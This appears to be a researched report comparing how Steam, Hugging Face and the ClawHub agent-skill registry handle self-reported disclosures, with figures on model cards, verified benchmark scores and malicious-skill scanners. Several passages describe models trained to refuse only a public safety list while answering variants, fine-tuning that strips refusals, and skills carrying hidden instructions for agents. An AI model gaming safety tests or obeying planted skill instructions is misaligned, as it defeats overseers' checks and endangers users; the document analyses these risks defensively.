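Researchers could use existing data to test how the label itself affects reviews. Wiesinger's data include 80 games from before 2024 whose developers added a disclosure later. Comparing each game's reviews from before and after the disclosure was added would hold most of the game's quality constant, unless the developer added the AI content at the same time.

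### When hiding AI use pays

If disclosure costs sales, developers have a reason to hide their AI use. But Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further when someone else exposes the AI use than when the user discloses it. Suppose disclosing AI art costs a developer 10% of sales and getting caught hiding it costs 30%. Hiding it then pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in three.

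Players currently do much of the work of detecting undisclosed AI use. Bazzaz and Cooper read 600 reviews that mention AI and found that some accused developers of hiding it. One reviewer used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to dispute a developer's claim to have always been open about AI. Another game's disclosure mentioned AI images only as "references and sources of inspiration", but a reviewer found hands with three fingers in the game. Bazzaz and Cooper don't report whether Valve acted on any of these complaints.

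Players notice careless AI use far more easily than careful use. A developer who corrects obvious errors, such as malformed fingers in AI-generated art, before release runs little risk of being caught, so the penalty for hiding AI use falls mostly on developers who hide it poorly.

Valve doesn't seem eager to check disclosures. Tom Giardino, of Steam's business team, said in October 2026 that Valve doesn't want to be "gatekeepers telling developers which tools they should or shouldn't use" (GamesRadar+'s *Valve acknowledges Steam's AI problem*). Valve could check disclosures without banning any tools, but it has little to gain from doing so. It takes a share of sales, and one estimate that Madanamootoo and Alla cite is that games with a disclosure had grossed about $660 million by late 2025.

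Half of new games now carry the label, so many developers disclose despite the risk of criticism, but this figure doesn't show how many of the other half should. VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* argues that real use is probably higher than the count and notes that 52% of developers in a 2025 industry survey worked at companies using generative AI. But that survey included office work and behind-the-scenes tools, so it can't be used to estimate how many disclosures are missing.

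No published study appears to have measured how accurate Steam's disclosures are. AI art leaves no trace comparable to the network traffic that researchers used to check privacy labels. To get better evidence, Valve could audit 500 of the roughly 10,000 new games that declare no AI each year, asking their developers for the sketches and layered working files behind five randomly chosen images. A determined developer could fake those files, but doing so would take much of the time that the AI had saved.

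## Hugging Face's model cards and verified test scores

A model hub is better placed than Valve to check a disclosure, because it holds the model and can run it, while Valve can't tell from a finished picture whether an AI made it. Hugging Face hosts models, datasets and small web apps that let visitors try a model in a browser. It also rents out computers for training and testing. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counted 765,973 model repositories (folders of files with a record of every change) there in July 2024, about ten times as many as in October 2022.

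### Who writes a model card

Whoever uploads a model also writes its card, a text file that the hub displays as the model's main page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card "should" cover the usual topics, including any biases and the datasets used in training. The file begins with a block of metadata, short entries that software can read and that the hub uses for labels and search filters. The uploader "can" use these entries to name a licence, the training datasets and the base model, which is the existing model the uploader started from.

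The page doesn't describe any of this as mandatory. Apple and Google require a privacy label before they accept a new app, but Hugging Face will publish a model without a card.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* recommends that a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer or sociologist who studies how technology affects society, all contribute to a card. A company might have all three, but a student uploading a personal project has to fill every role alone. Hugging Face's users found the section on risks the longest and hardest to complete, according to an internal study cited in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025).

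### What the cards contain

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 32,111 model cards on the hub in October 2022. Fewer than half of the repositories had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. About 74% of the cards described the model's training, but only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. For the 100 most-downloaded models, the shares were 39% and 47%, respectively.

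Far fewer than 17.4% of the cards had useful information on limitations. Rao and colleagues re-examined the same set of cards and found that 95% of the risk sections were exact copies of one another, and only 322 cards had risk text of their own.

Rao and colleagues found a section on risks or limitations in 64,116 (14%) of the 461,181 cards on the hub by July 2024. But 52,983 of these sections were Hugging Face's template, which the uploader had not filled in. Only 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, described an actual risk. Chakraborti and colleagues used a different method and found that 2.2% of 456,545 models that were ready to use in June 2024 had documentation of risks, and 15.9% had documentation of evaluation.

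Popular models have much fuller cards. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found that all but two had a card. About three quarters had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. The analysis relied partly on keywords from a US government list of AI risks, and a card can mention "security" without reporting any security tests.

| Study | Sample | Information on risks or safety |
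|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | 17.4% had a limitations section |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, June 2024 | 2.2% documented risks |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, July 2024 | 14% had a risk section, 2% described a risk |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | 75.2% had safety-specific fields |

Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card covered safety. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google used many safety terms, while cards for Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, used few. This suggests that the amount of safety information depends on each company's habits rather than on user demand.

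### Missing statements and false ones

All four studies measure what model cards leave out, but none measures how many of the cards' statements are false, so there is no error rate for model cards comparable to those researchers found for privacy labels.

Hugging Face could easily find most missing statements with a short program that compares each risk section with the blank template. The program would have flagged all 52,983 unfilled sections. Filling them in takes longer. For an experiment, a Hugging Face employee on Liang's team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes. At that rate, one person could write cards for 1,000 models in about four months. Downloads of the 42 models also rose moderately afterwards compared with those of similar models, which gives developers a self-interested reason to write a card.

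However, requiring a risk section would probably lead to more copied text, and a statement that is true of one model can be false of a modified version. Suppose a developer writes that a chatbot refuses to help with weapons. Someone else retrains the chatbot so that it no longer refuses anything and uploads the new version with the old card. The card would pass a presence check because no section is blank, even though its most important sentence is now false.

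A card can also be entirely accurate and still omit the most likely harm. Rao and colleagues compared the risks described in model cards with the incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm caused by AI. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but developers wrote mostly about technical limits, safety failures and bias. The researchers suspect that developers find it hard to predict how other people will use a model.

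Competition may make the omissions worse. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 7,902 open-source models and found that developers who reported test results were also more likely to document risks. But among the 789 models on the hub's largest leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to come with information about their risks. This is a correlation, and the developers of the top models may differ in other ways. Still, it is a reason for caution about the system Hugging Face built next, which gives test scores more prominence.

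### How a score reaches a model's page

Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026. The company complained in *Community Evals* (2026) that model cards, papers and testing sites often give different scores for the same model. In one example from the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test because different sources ran it with different settings.

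As set out in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a score now reaches a model's page in four steps:

1. The maintainer of a benchmark, or standard test, uploads its questions as a dataset with a definition file. The definition file names each task. If the benchmark uses Inspect, an open-source testing tool, the file also sets the prompt and the method of grading. Hugging Face has to approve the benchmark before it gets a leaderboard.
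2. Someone tests a model and writes the result in a small score file. The file must give the benchmark, the task and the score. The date, the settings and a link to the test's logs are optional.
3. The model's author puts the score file in the model's repository. Anyone else can submit one as a pull request, which is a proposed change that the author may accept or close. While the request is open, the score appears on the model's page with a "community" badge.
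4. The hub collects the scores from all the repositories and ranks the models on the benchmark's page.

Most of this makes self-reported disclosures neater without checking them. A developer whose model scored 65% could type 95% in the score file, and these four steps might not catch it. A "source" badge links to logs or a paper that readers can check, but the hub doesn't promise that anyone has checked them.

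The common format makes consistency checks easier. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that collects test results from many sources, has written a program that copies scores to Hugging Face. Before submitting a score, the program checks whether Hugging Face already has one for the same model and task, and flags a conflict if the two differ. Hugging Face could run the same comparison across the whole hub and ask developers to explain large gaps.

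### What the "verified" badge means

A test score gets the "verified" badge only if the score file contains a valid token, which shows that the test ran with Inspect in Hugging Face Jobs, the company's service for running programs on its own machines. The developer therefore can't get the badge by typing in a better number. This behavioural test provides evidence beyond the developer's word, which neither Apple's nor Google's privacy label does.

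But the badge covers only one model's score on one test, and it may not identify which version of the model was tested. The documented format has an optional field for the benchmark's version but none for the model's. The token may record the model's version, but Hugging Face describes the token only as "cryptographic proof of auditable evaluation". If a developer replaces the weights after the test, readers need to know whether the badge still applies. Hugging Face could make this possible to check by storing a digital fingerprint of the weights with each score.

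Developers can also choose which run to publish. Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points. A developer who runs the test ten times and publishes the best result will overstate the score by about three points on average, even though the published run is genuine. Hugging Face could prevent this by publishing every run, or by running the test itself without telling the developer when.

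According to the launch post, the badge proves that others can reproduce a result, but whether they can depends on the test. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, uses an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to decide whether each answer is correct. If OpenAI withdraws o3-mini, nobody will be able to repeat the test exactly, and another grader might be stricter.

A model's training data may also have included the test answers, and Hugging Face admits that the system won't stop developers "training on test sets". A model that has memorised a benchmark can get a high score that passes the hub's checks, but it may do much worse on new questions. A developer could game a safety test in the same way, by training a model to refuse the exact requests on a public list while it still answers slightly different ones. Keeping some of the questions secret would help, but it would also make the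 test harder for outsiders to examine.

The word "verified" can mislead readers, as Google's badge for a security review can. The EvalEval Coalition gives its own "verified" checkmark to results submitted through an organisation's official Hugging Face account. According to the coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, this tells readers that the numbers "come straight from the source". The checkmark confirms who reported the results, but the results could still be false.

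### Authors can remove other people's scores

Suppose a developer states on a model card that its chatbot complies with 1% of harmful requests. An outside researcher tests the chatbot, gets 30%, and submits the result. The score appears on the model's page with a community badge, but the developer can remove it by closing the submission.

The documentation makes no exception for scores with the verified badge. The closed request normally stays in the repository's history, where a determined reader can find it, but most people who download a model will never look there. The person with the strongest reason to hide a bad safety score therefore decides whether users see it.

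Model authors need some protection, because anyone can submit a score, including a rival or someone who set up the test badly. Letting authors remove scores that were typed in by hand is a reasonable way to deal with errors and spam. Removal makes less sense when the test ran on Hugging Face's own machines. The hub could let authors reply to a verified score without letting them hide it.

Benchmark maintainers have a similar power. If they dispute a model's results, they can hide the model from their leaderboard, which also removes its results for that benchmark from the model's page, according to Hugging Face. This lets the benchmark's experts deal with cheating, but it also hides the evidence. Users would learn more from a note that the score is disputed.

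### How many verified scores concern safety

There is no published count of verified scores, but a short program could produce one. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* shows that the public interface marks each score on a leaderboard as verified or not.

Few of them are likely to concern safety. *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026*, by Hugging Face's testing team, OpenEvals, lists 11 official benchmarks from early in the year. Its categories are maths, knowledge, coding, vision, agents and language, with none for safety. Hugging Face has since approved other benchmarks, including ResearchClawBench and WildClawBench, so there may now be one for safety.

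Hugging Face has deliberately kept the list short. In a discussion on the hub called *New Benchmark Dataset*, a staff member explained that the company wanted to build up its existing benchmarks before adding more. The system also couldn't yet run tests that needed custom code. That rules out some safety tests, such as those in which an agent works in a simulated office. But a simpler test could send a model harmful requests and have a second model judge the answers, which is close to how Humanity's Last Exam already works.

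*New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More* describes four earlier leaderboards on Hugging Face, one of which ranked models on trust and safety. The lack of safety tests on the early 2026 list therefore seems to reflect Hugging Face's priorities more than its ability to include them.

Models that developers offer only through an API can't take part. A reply in Gong's forum thread, *Add haifan-gong/CTGroundBench to the Benchmark allow-list*, points out that scores are stored in a model's own repository, and these models have no repository on the hub. This excludes most of the strongest models from the leading American labs.

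### What testing a thousand models would cost

The EvalEval Coalition has collected about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models and estimates that rerunning the tests would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". If the total is between $200,000 and $900,000, each result would cost about $1 to $4 on average, and running five safety tests on a model would cost about $5 to $20.

A rough bottom-up calculation gives a similar result. Suppose the five tests contain 10,000 prompts and a mid-sized model writes 500 tokens in reply to each. On a rented chip that costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second, generating the answers takes about 83 minutes and costs about $4. If a second model reads 1,000 tokens to grade each answer, at $1 per million tokens, grading adds $10, for a total of about $14.

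A very large model that reasons at length before it answers costs more to test. If it writes 5,000 tokens per prompt and needs eight of the same chips to produce 2,000 tokens a second, the tests take about seven hours and cost nearly $180, including grading.

If 100 of the thousand most-downloaded models are that large and the rest are mid-sized, testing them all would cost about $30,000. Staff would probably cost more than the computing, because some models need special software or a particular prompt format. At half an hour each, a thousand models would take one person three months, which adds $50,000 at $100 an hour. Many popular models aren't chatbots and need different tests or none, which would lower the cost.

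According to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*, the company's old Open LLM Leaderboard tested more than 11,000 models, though for ability and not for safety. Microsoft does run safety tests on models in its cloud catalogue.

Testing all 766,000 repositories in the 2024 count at $14 each would have cost nearly $11 million, and the results would soon have been out of date. A hub could reasonably test popular models first and add others when their downloads pass a threshold.

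### Checking licence claims

A licence is one of the few parts of a model card that software can check without running the model. Of the top 500 models, 425 had an explicit licence, so software that checked for one would have flagged the other 75.

A consistency check can also compare a derived model's licence with that of its base model. Meta's Llama models, for example, have a custom licence with rules on acceptable use. If someone retrains a Llama model and labels the result with the MIT licence, which has no such rules, they are offering users freedoms they probably have no right to give. The hub already has both labels and could compare them automatically wherever the uploader has named the base model.

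*Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) cites a recent audit of licence integrity that followed models from Hugging Face to projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A licence's conditions can disappear at any step, including when a developer builds a model into an app. Hugging Face can fix a wrong label on its own pages but not on GitHub.

Some conflicts are harder for software to resolve. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users very broad rights. A usage policy on Alibaba's website restricts what people may do with the models, but the model cards don't mention it. Chae and colleagues argue that the Apache licence doesn't allow such restrictions. Both documents are genuine, so a hub could warn users about the conflict but couldn't tell them which one a court would follow. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models,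 so the problem isn't rare.

A licence check also can't show whether the developer had the right to use the training data. A model trained on pirated books can still have a complete and consistent licence.

### Derived models

Much of the hub consists of altered copies of other models. Uploaders fine-tune a model by training it further, quantise it by storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or merge several models into one. Others publish an adapter, a small file that changes how a base model behaves.

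Testing the original doesn't establish how any of these copies will behave. Quantising usually changes a model only a little, but fine-tuning can remove its refusals altogether. The verified system can test a copy the same way as an original, but users may not see the result because leaderboards show only base models unless the benchmark's maintainer changes the setting.

Hugging Face also needs to know which model a copy came from, but uploaders don't have to name the base model. The hub displays the base model if they name it, and can work out whether the copy is, say, an adapter or a merge. Lu, Qian and Jin collected metadata on 191,375 repositories in May 2026, mostly for small and derived models. Experts checked 200 cases and could identify the broader model family in 158, but could confirm the specific parent model in only 56 (28%). The researchers used this sample to test their method,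 so the 28% isn't an estimate for the whole hub, but the check does show that a copy's model family, such as Llama, is often much easier to establish than its specific parent.

Hugging Face could check many of these claims from the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model will resemble its base model much more closely than an unrelated model would. An adapter has to fit the layers of its base model. Comparing weights wouldn't work for distilled models, whose weights can be entirely different from those of the model they imitate, so the hub would have to ask for the developer's training records.

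### How Hugging Face has moderated models

Hugging Face began with very few rules. Gorwa and Veale report that its 2021 terms of service barred "misleading or unlawful" content and let the company remove anything that concerned it. After the GPT-4chan affair, it published a content policy with guidelines for comments, but for models it only invited public discussion. In June 2023 it replaced the policy with a single list of restrictions for everything on the hub.

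The list includes "intentionally deceptive" content, so Hugging Face could already remove a model whose developer had lied in the card. None of the cases Gorwa and Veale describe involved such a lie. The company reacted to a model's purpose or to the outcry over it, not to a test that contradicted the developer's claims.

In 2023 Hugging Face removed two voice models that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing. Staff cited the licence of the software behind one of them, which prohibited "religious and political activities". Hugging Face at first redacted the record of the takedown request, but after press coverage it revealed more and said the request had come from the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether officials had applied pressure. GitHub had received similar requests from China in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the models worldwide.

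The case shows a risk in asking a hub to enforce terms that developers write. Hugging Face lets uploaders choose any licence, including one they wrote themselves, and its policy is to restrict content that breaks an applicable licence. Even a simple-looking clause, such as a ban on political use, can require a hub's staff to decide whether a piece of satire breaks it.

Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs can most easily judge a model by its intended use, which they can often infer from its name and description. It takes much more work to find out how people actually use a model or how they could use it, and testing helps only with the latter.

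The hub can at least restrict downloads to users who accept a licence and share their contact details. But the uploader decides whether to apply this restriction, as well as what to write in the model card.

### What Hugging Face gains and loses

Hugging Face depends on people uploading models, and in 2022 its number of repositories doubled about every 22 weeks. Each required field slows uploading a little, and developers who dislike the rules can move to GitHub or to another hub such as ModelScope. That is probably why model cards remain optional even though the company has promoted them for years.

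Verifying test scores is more attractive to Hugging Face than checking privacy labels is to Apple. Checking labels would cost Apple money and mostly lead to disputes, whereas each verified score can bring Hugging Face some income because the tests run on machines it rents out. But developers who pay for tests will choose ones that make their models look good. A developer who suspects that a model is unsafe has no reason to buy a safety test, and the present rules don't require one.

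The company also has to keep the goodwill of open-source developers. Some users objected when it blocked GPT-4chan, and one argued that "a model is a tool". Community Evals appeals to these developers. Its launch post is subtitled "Because we're done trusting black-box leaderboards over the community", and InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* reported that early reactions were few but largely positive. Publishing a bad safety score against a model author's wishes would be less popular, especially if the author is a large company whose models bring many people to the site.

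On the other hand, businesses that build products on open models have good reason to want scores they can trust, and they are potential customers for Hugging Face's paid services. Instead of relying on volunteers, the company could pay for safety tests of the thousand most-downloaded models itself. At the prices above, each round would cost about $80,000 in computing and staff time.

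## ClawHub's scanning of AI agent skills

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff et al., 2025) studied 119,274 GPTs collected in May 2024. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that people share through OpenAI's GPT Store, and some contain add-ons called Actions, which send users' data to outside services. Each Action describes the data it asks for in plain language, so the researchers could use a language model to compare 4,592 Actions with their privacy policies without running the Actions. The policies left out most of the types of data the Actions asked for, and only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. In a hand-checked sample, the model's precision was 87% and its recall 99%. Some developers had linked to an empty page or to OpenAI's own privacy policy. OpenAI also banned Actions from collecting passwords and other credentials,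 but 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions had one that did. OpenAI required the policies and could have run the same comparison itself.

ClawHub is the public registry of agent skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on its user's own computer. An agent skill is a newer kind of add-on, a folder of instructions, and sometimes code, that an agent loads to do a particular task. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) explains that OpenClaw can run commands, change files and send requests over the internet. The security company Snyk says a skill gets all the powers of the agent that loads it, including any access to stored passwords.

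Every skill must have a text file called SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name and description and then tells the agent what to do. A skill for summarising spreadsheets, for example, might tell the agent which columns to read and include a short script to add them up. Many skills have no script. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,497 software-engineering skills from four registries and found that 64% consisted mainly of written instructions.

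A registry can therefore read most of what it distributes. The description is a self-reported disclosure, which the registry can compare with the instructions and code in the same folder.

### From no review to several scanners

At first, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub without a security review, according to Snyk. In early February 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (12%), 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that the count later rose to 824 as the registry grew.

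OpenClaw's creator first responded by letting users report skills, according to Secure Blink. Within days, OpenClaw had also added automatic scanning by VirusTotal. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) dates this to 9 February or shortly before. ClawHub approved skills that VirusTotal rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw told users that the scanning was "not a silver bullet" and gave publishers an email address for disputing false alarms.

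A virus scanner is poorly suited to detecting many of the risks. OpenClaw gives the example of a well-meaning skill that contains no malware but leads an agent to use a tool that can wipe a company's live system if the agent picks the wrong option. OpenClaw next tried an AI reviewer built on OpenAI's Codex, and then worked with the chipmaker NVIDIA on a more open system. By the end of May 2026, ClawHub was running three scanners and passing their results to ClawScan, an AI reviewer that also considers the skill's origin and moderation history. ClawScan rates each skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

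Every published skill now also has a Skill Card, which shows who published it, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub verifies all of this and does not rely on the publisher's own description. This is the opposite of privacy labels, which developers fill in themselves. But the card's account of what a skill can do is only as reliable as the scanning behind it, so the word "verified" calls for the same caution as the badge on Hugging Face's test scores.

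### What each scanner reads

The three scanners examine different parts of a skill:

- VirusTotal checks the files with about 70 antivirus engines and looks up the reputation of the files and of any web addresses in them. It mainly finds known malware.
- ClawHub's static analysis searches the text and code for fixed patterns, such as dangerous commands or a password left in a script.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model. It reads the instructions and the capabilities that the skill declares, and looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between the skill's stated purpose and its behaviour.

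*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, ClawHub was also using AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese company Tencent. AI-Infra-Guard uses an AI agent to compare what a skill's SKILL.md file describes with what its code does.

A warning from SkillSpector doesn't block a skill, and it often describes a risk that the publisher has disclosed. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got a risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because it works as described. ClawScan rated a skill for controlling Roku televisions suspicious because it could also take commands through the messaging app Telegram, which its documentation didn't properly disclose. A known OpenClaw maintainer had published the skill, and Koc and colleagues don't think the maintainer meant any harm.

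### How much the scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, published the scanners' results for the latest versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them (53%), but only 468 were flagged by all three. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were each flagged by only one scanner. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both.

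| Scanner | Skills flagged | Flagged by this scanner only |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 1,821 |
| Static analysis | 4,434 (6.6%) | 805 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 26,527 |

Much of this disagreement comes from how often SkillSpector flags skills. It accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged. The 10.4% is the overlap between SkillSpector and static analysis, which both flagged 3,511 of the 33,779 skills that either did. SkillSpector flags over seven times as many skills as static analysis, so the overlap would have been only 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. It flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with the 49% expected by chance.

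VirusTotal and static analysis flag similar numbers of skills, so their overlap of 6.5% is better evidence that scanners really do disagree.

ClawScan rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. Of those 206, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, while 50 had no flag from any scanner. Koc and colleagues conclude that each scanner specialises in different risks and that a registry needs several. However, ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it rates a skill, so its agreement with VirusTotal isn't independent evidence that either is right.

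### Why low overlap doesn't show which scanner is right

Suppose two scanners each flag 100 skills in a registry, but only ten skills appear on both lists. The overlap is 10 of the 190 flagged skills, or about 5%. If one scanner looks for malware and the other for careless handling of passwords, all 190 skills could have real problems. Or only the malware scanner might be reliable, and 90 of the other scanner's flags might be false alarms. Both scanners could also be wrong about nearly everything. The overlap is about 5% in all of these cases, so someone has to examine the skills to find out which case applies.

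High agreement wouldn't settle the matter either. SkillSpector and ClawScan both use language models, which may share the same mistakes.

Overlap also varies a lot with the sample. Cao and colleagues looked up the results for ClawHub's software-engineering skills in late June. VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 19.6% of them, VirusTotal alone flagged 11.4%, and SkillSpector alone flagged 17.3%. The overlap was about 41% of the skills flagged by either scanner, compared with 9.4% across the whole registry a month earlier. VirusTotal flagged 31% of the software-engineering skills, four times its rate across the registry.

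OpenClaw has since published ClawScan as an open tool. Its documentation cites Koc and colleagues as evidence that several scanners with a configurable judge work better than any single scanner. That may be true, but the paper doesn't show it. Koc and colleagues state that they measured agreement, not correctness.

### Error rates against human judgement

To measure the scanners' correctness, Xiong and Zhang (*After the Party*, 2026) had people judge a sample of skills. They started with 61,990 ClawHub skills that had June results from an AI-based scanner, static analysis and VirusTotal. They kept the 276 whose current version exactly matched a copy in a March archive. From these they drew 180 skills, 80 flagged by at least one scanner and 100 flagged by none.

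Two reviewers with five and seven years' experience independently judged all 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it had a definite problem that deserved human review, a much broader standard than malice, though using sensitive powers wasn't enough by itself. In the end, they flagged 69.

The results below are weighted to represent all 276:

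| Scanner | Flags that were correct | Problem skills it caught | Acceptable skills it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-based scanner | 67% | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 15% |

The reviewers found a problem in 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, so a clean result from all three scanners is fairly weak evidence that a skill is acceptable.

On this sample, flagging a skill whenever any of the three scanners did would add little beyond false alarms to the AI-based scanner's results. By a rough calculation from the published rates, about 107 of the 276 skills had a problem. The AI-based scanner caught about 65 of these and wrongly flagged about 32 others. Adding the other two scanners produced about 25 more flags, of which only four or five were correct.

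That isn't a reason to drop VirusTotal. The reviewers' standard counted malware and poor documentation as the same problem, but malware, though rare, does far more damage. The sample is also small and excludes every skill that had appeared or changed since March, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of ClawHub.

### Tests on known malicious skills

Yang and colleagues tested the scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven existing datasets. Some came from public registries, and researchers had written the others as tests. The team rechecked the labels of the registry skills and agreed with only 95 of the 157 "malicious" labels from an earlier study. They left out skills that were risky but not malicious, or whose purpose was unclear.

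They ran the AI-based scanners with three different language models, which produced the ranges below.

| Scanner | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked | AI cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | 7.4% | 0% | None |
| SkillSpector | 69–94% | 7–22% | $0.003–$0.16 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 80–88% | 7–14% | $0.005–$0.55 |
| skill-vetter | 92–95% | 6–31% | $0.001–$0.51 |

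The most accurate combination paired skill-vetter, a community tool that no registry in the study used, with Qwen3.6, a fairly small open model. It caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones. More expensive models weren't reliably better.

SkillSpector's results are hard to reconcile with the earlier data, in which it flagged only 14 (7%) of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious. Koc and colleagues suggest that the evidence against those skills was in their code and history, which SkillSpector doesn't fully examine. But SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills, and flagging that many at random would have caught about half of the 206.

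Even the best-performing scanner would produce mostly false alarms on a real registry, because malicious skills are rare there. Suppose 0.3% of 84,560 skills are malicious, in line with ClawScan's verdicts. A scanner with skill-vetter's error rates would correctly block about 236 skills and wrongly block about 5,300. Only 4% of its alarms would be correct. Automated checks of privacy labels also have a precision problem, but a much smaller one. If ClawScan had missed nine out of ten malicious skills, so that the true share were 3%, still only 31% of the scanner's alarms would be correct.

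Access to passwords, settings or similar data accounted for 36% of the findings behind wrongly blocked skills. One scanner blocked a phone-call service for sending an access key back to the company that had issued it, which is how logging in normally works. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the revised version wrongly blocked 9 skills in one set of 150 harmless ones, down from about 66. It also missed fewer malicious skills.

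AI-based scanners can also give different verdicts on an unchanged skill. The researchers ran each one three times with the same model and settings. On the hardest dataset, SkillSpector gave inconsistent verdicts on 57% of the skills and AI-Infra-Guard on 64%. On easier datasets, the figures were as low as 12% and 11%. A publisher whose skill gets a bad verdict could reasonably ask for another scan and sometimes get a different verdict.

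### How long human review would take

In the same study, Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills. The reports advised against installing up to 45.8% of the skills, or about 38,700. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of those would take one person about 6,450 hours, or roughly three and a half years of full-time work.

Ten minutes is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a review that only involves reading the files. A typical SKILL.md is about 4,000 to 5,500 characters long, so a reviewer could read it and glance at any scripts but wouldn't have time to run the skill.

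At $50 an hour, the review would cost about $320,000. Scanning the same skills with SkillSpector costs between about $270 and $13,700, depending on the language model.

The backlog would also keep growing. OpenClaw says it scans thousands of newly published items every day. If 2,000 were published a day and SkillSpector advised against the same share of them, checking its warnings would take 19 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

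ClawHub could start by reviewing warnings about the most popular skills. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of skills received 47% of all downloads. If SkillSpector warns about these skills at the usual rate, reviewing the warnings would take about 645 hours, or four months for one person. This would protect many users from problems in established skills, but a new malicious skill could do a lot of harm before it became popular enough for anyone to review it.

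Ordinary users don't fill the gap, since 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment in June.

### What an agent does with a skill

A reviewer who understands every word of a skill still can't know exactly what an agent will do with it. Taneja and Weber (2026) tested this in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the documentation for 39 skills, each from a different publisher. ClawScan and every scanner had rated these skills clean. The agent worked in disposable containers, which kept it away from real files and passwords. The researchers recorded its commands and compared them with the code examples in each skill's documentation.

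The agent ran 144 commands. Only two appeared word for word in the documents. Another 92 differed from the documented commands but performed a type of action shown in the documents' code examples. The remaining 50 (35%) performed a type of action that none of the code examples showed.

The word-for-word result is weak evidence of a problem, because an agent might check that a programming language is installed before adding a package, or split one step into three, as a careful person would. The 35% matters more, because someone who reviewed only the code examples wouldn't have expected those commands. But all 50 were ordinary commands in the researchers' most general category, and none was of a more serious kind than any in the document. They came from just 14 of the 39 skills.

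An earlier run with 93 commands gave similar results. Both runs were limited to a narrow set of skills whose documents contained at least one specific type of action, such as installing software. Taneja and Weber's company makes a tool that checks an agent's commands before they run, so the company benefits from the conclusion that scanning skills isn't enough.

The conclusion still holds, because a skill's instructions don't fully determine what the agent does. That also depends on the user's request, the files on the computer, the language model and the permissions the user has granted. Suppose a skill tells an agent to delete old log files when a disk is nearly full. This would free some space on a student's laptop, but on a hospital's server it might destroy records that the hospital has to keep. The skill's description is accurate in both cases, so no scan of its text could show which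 outcome to expect.

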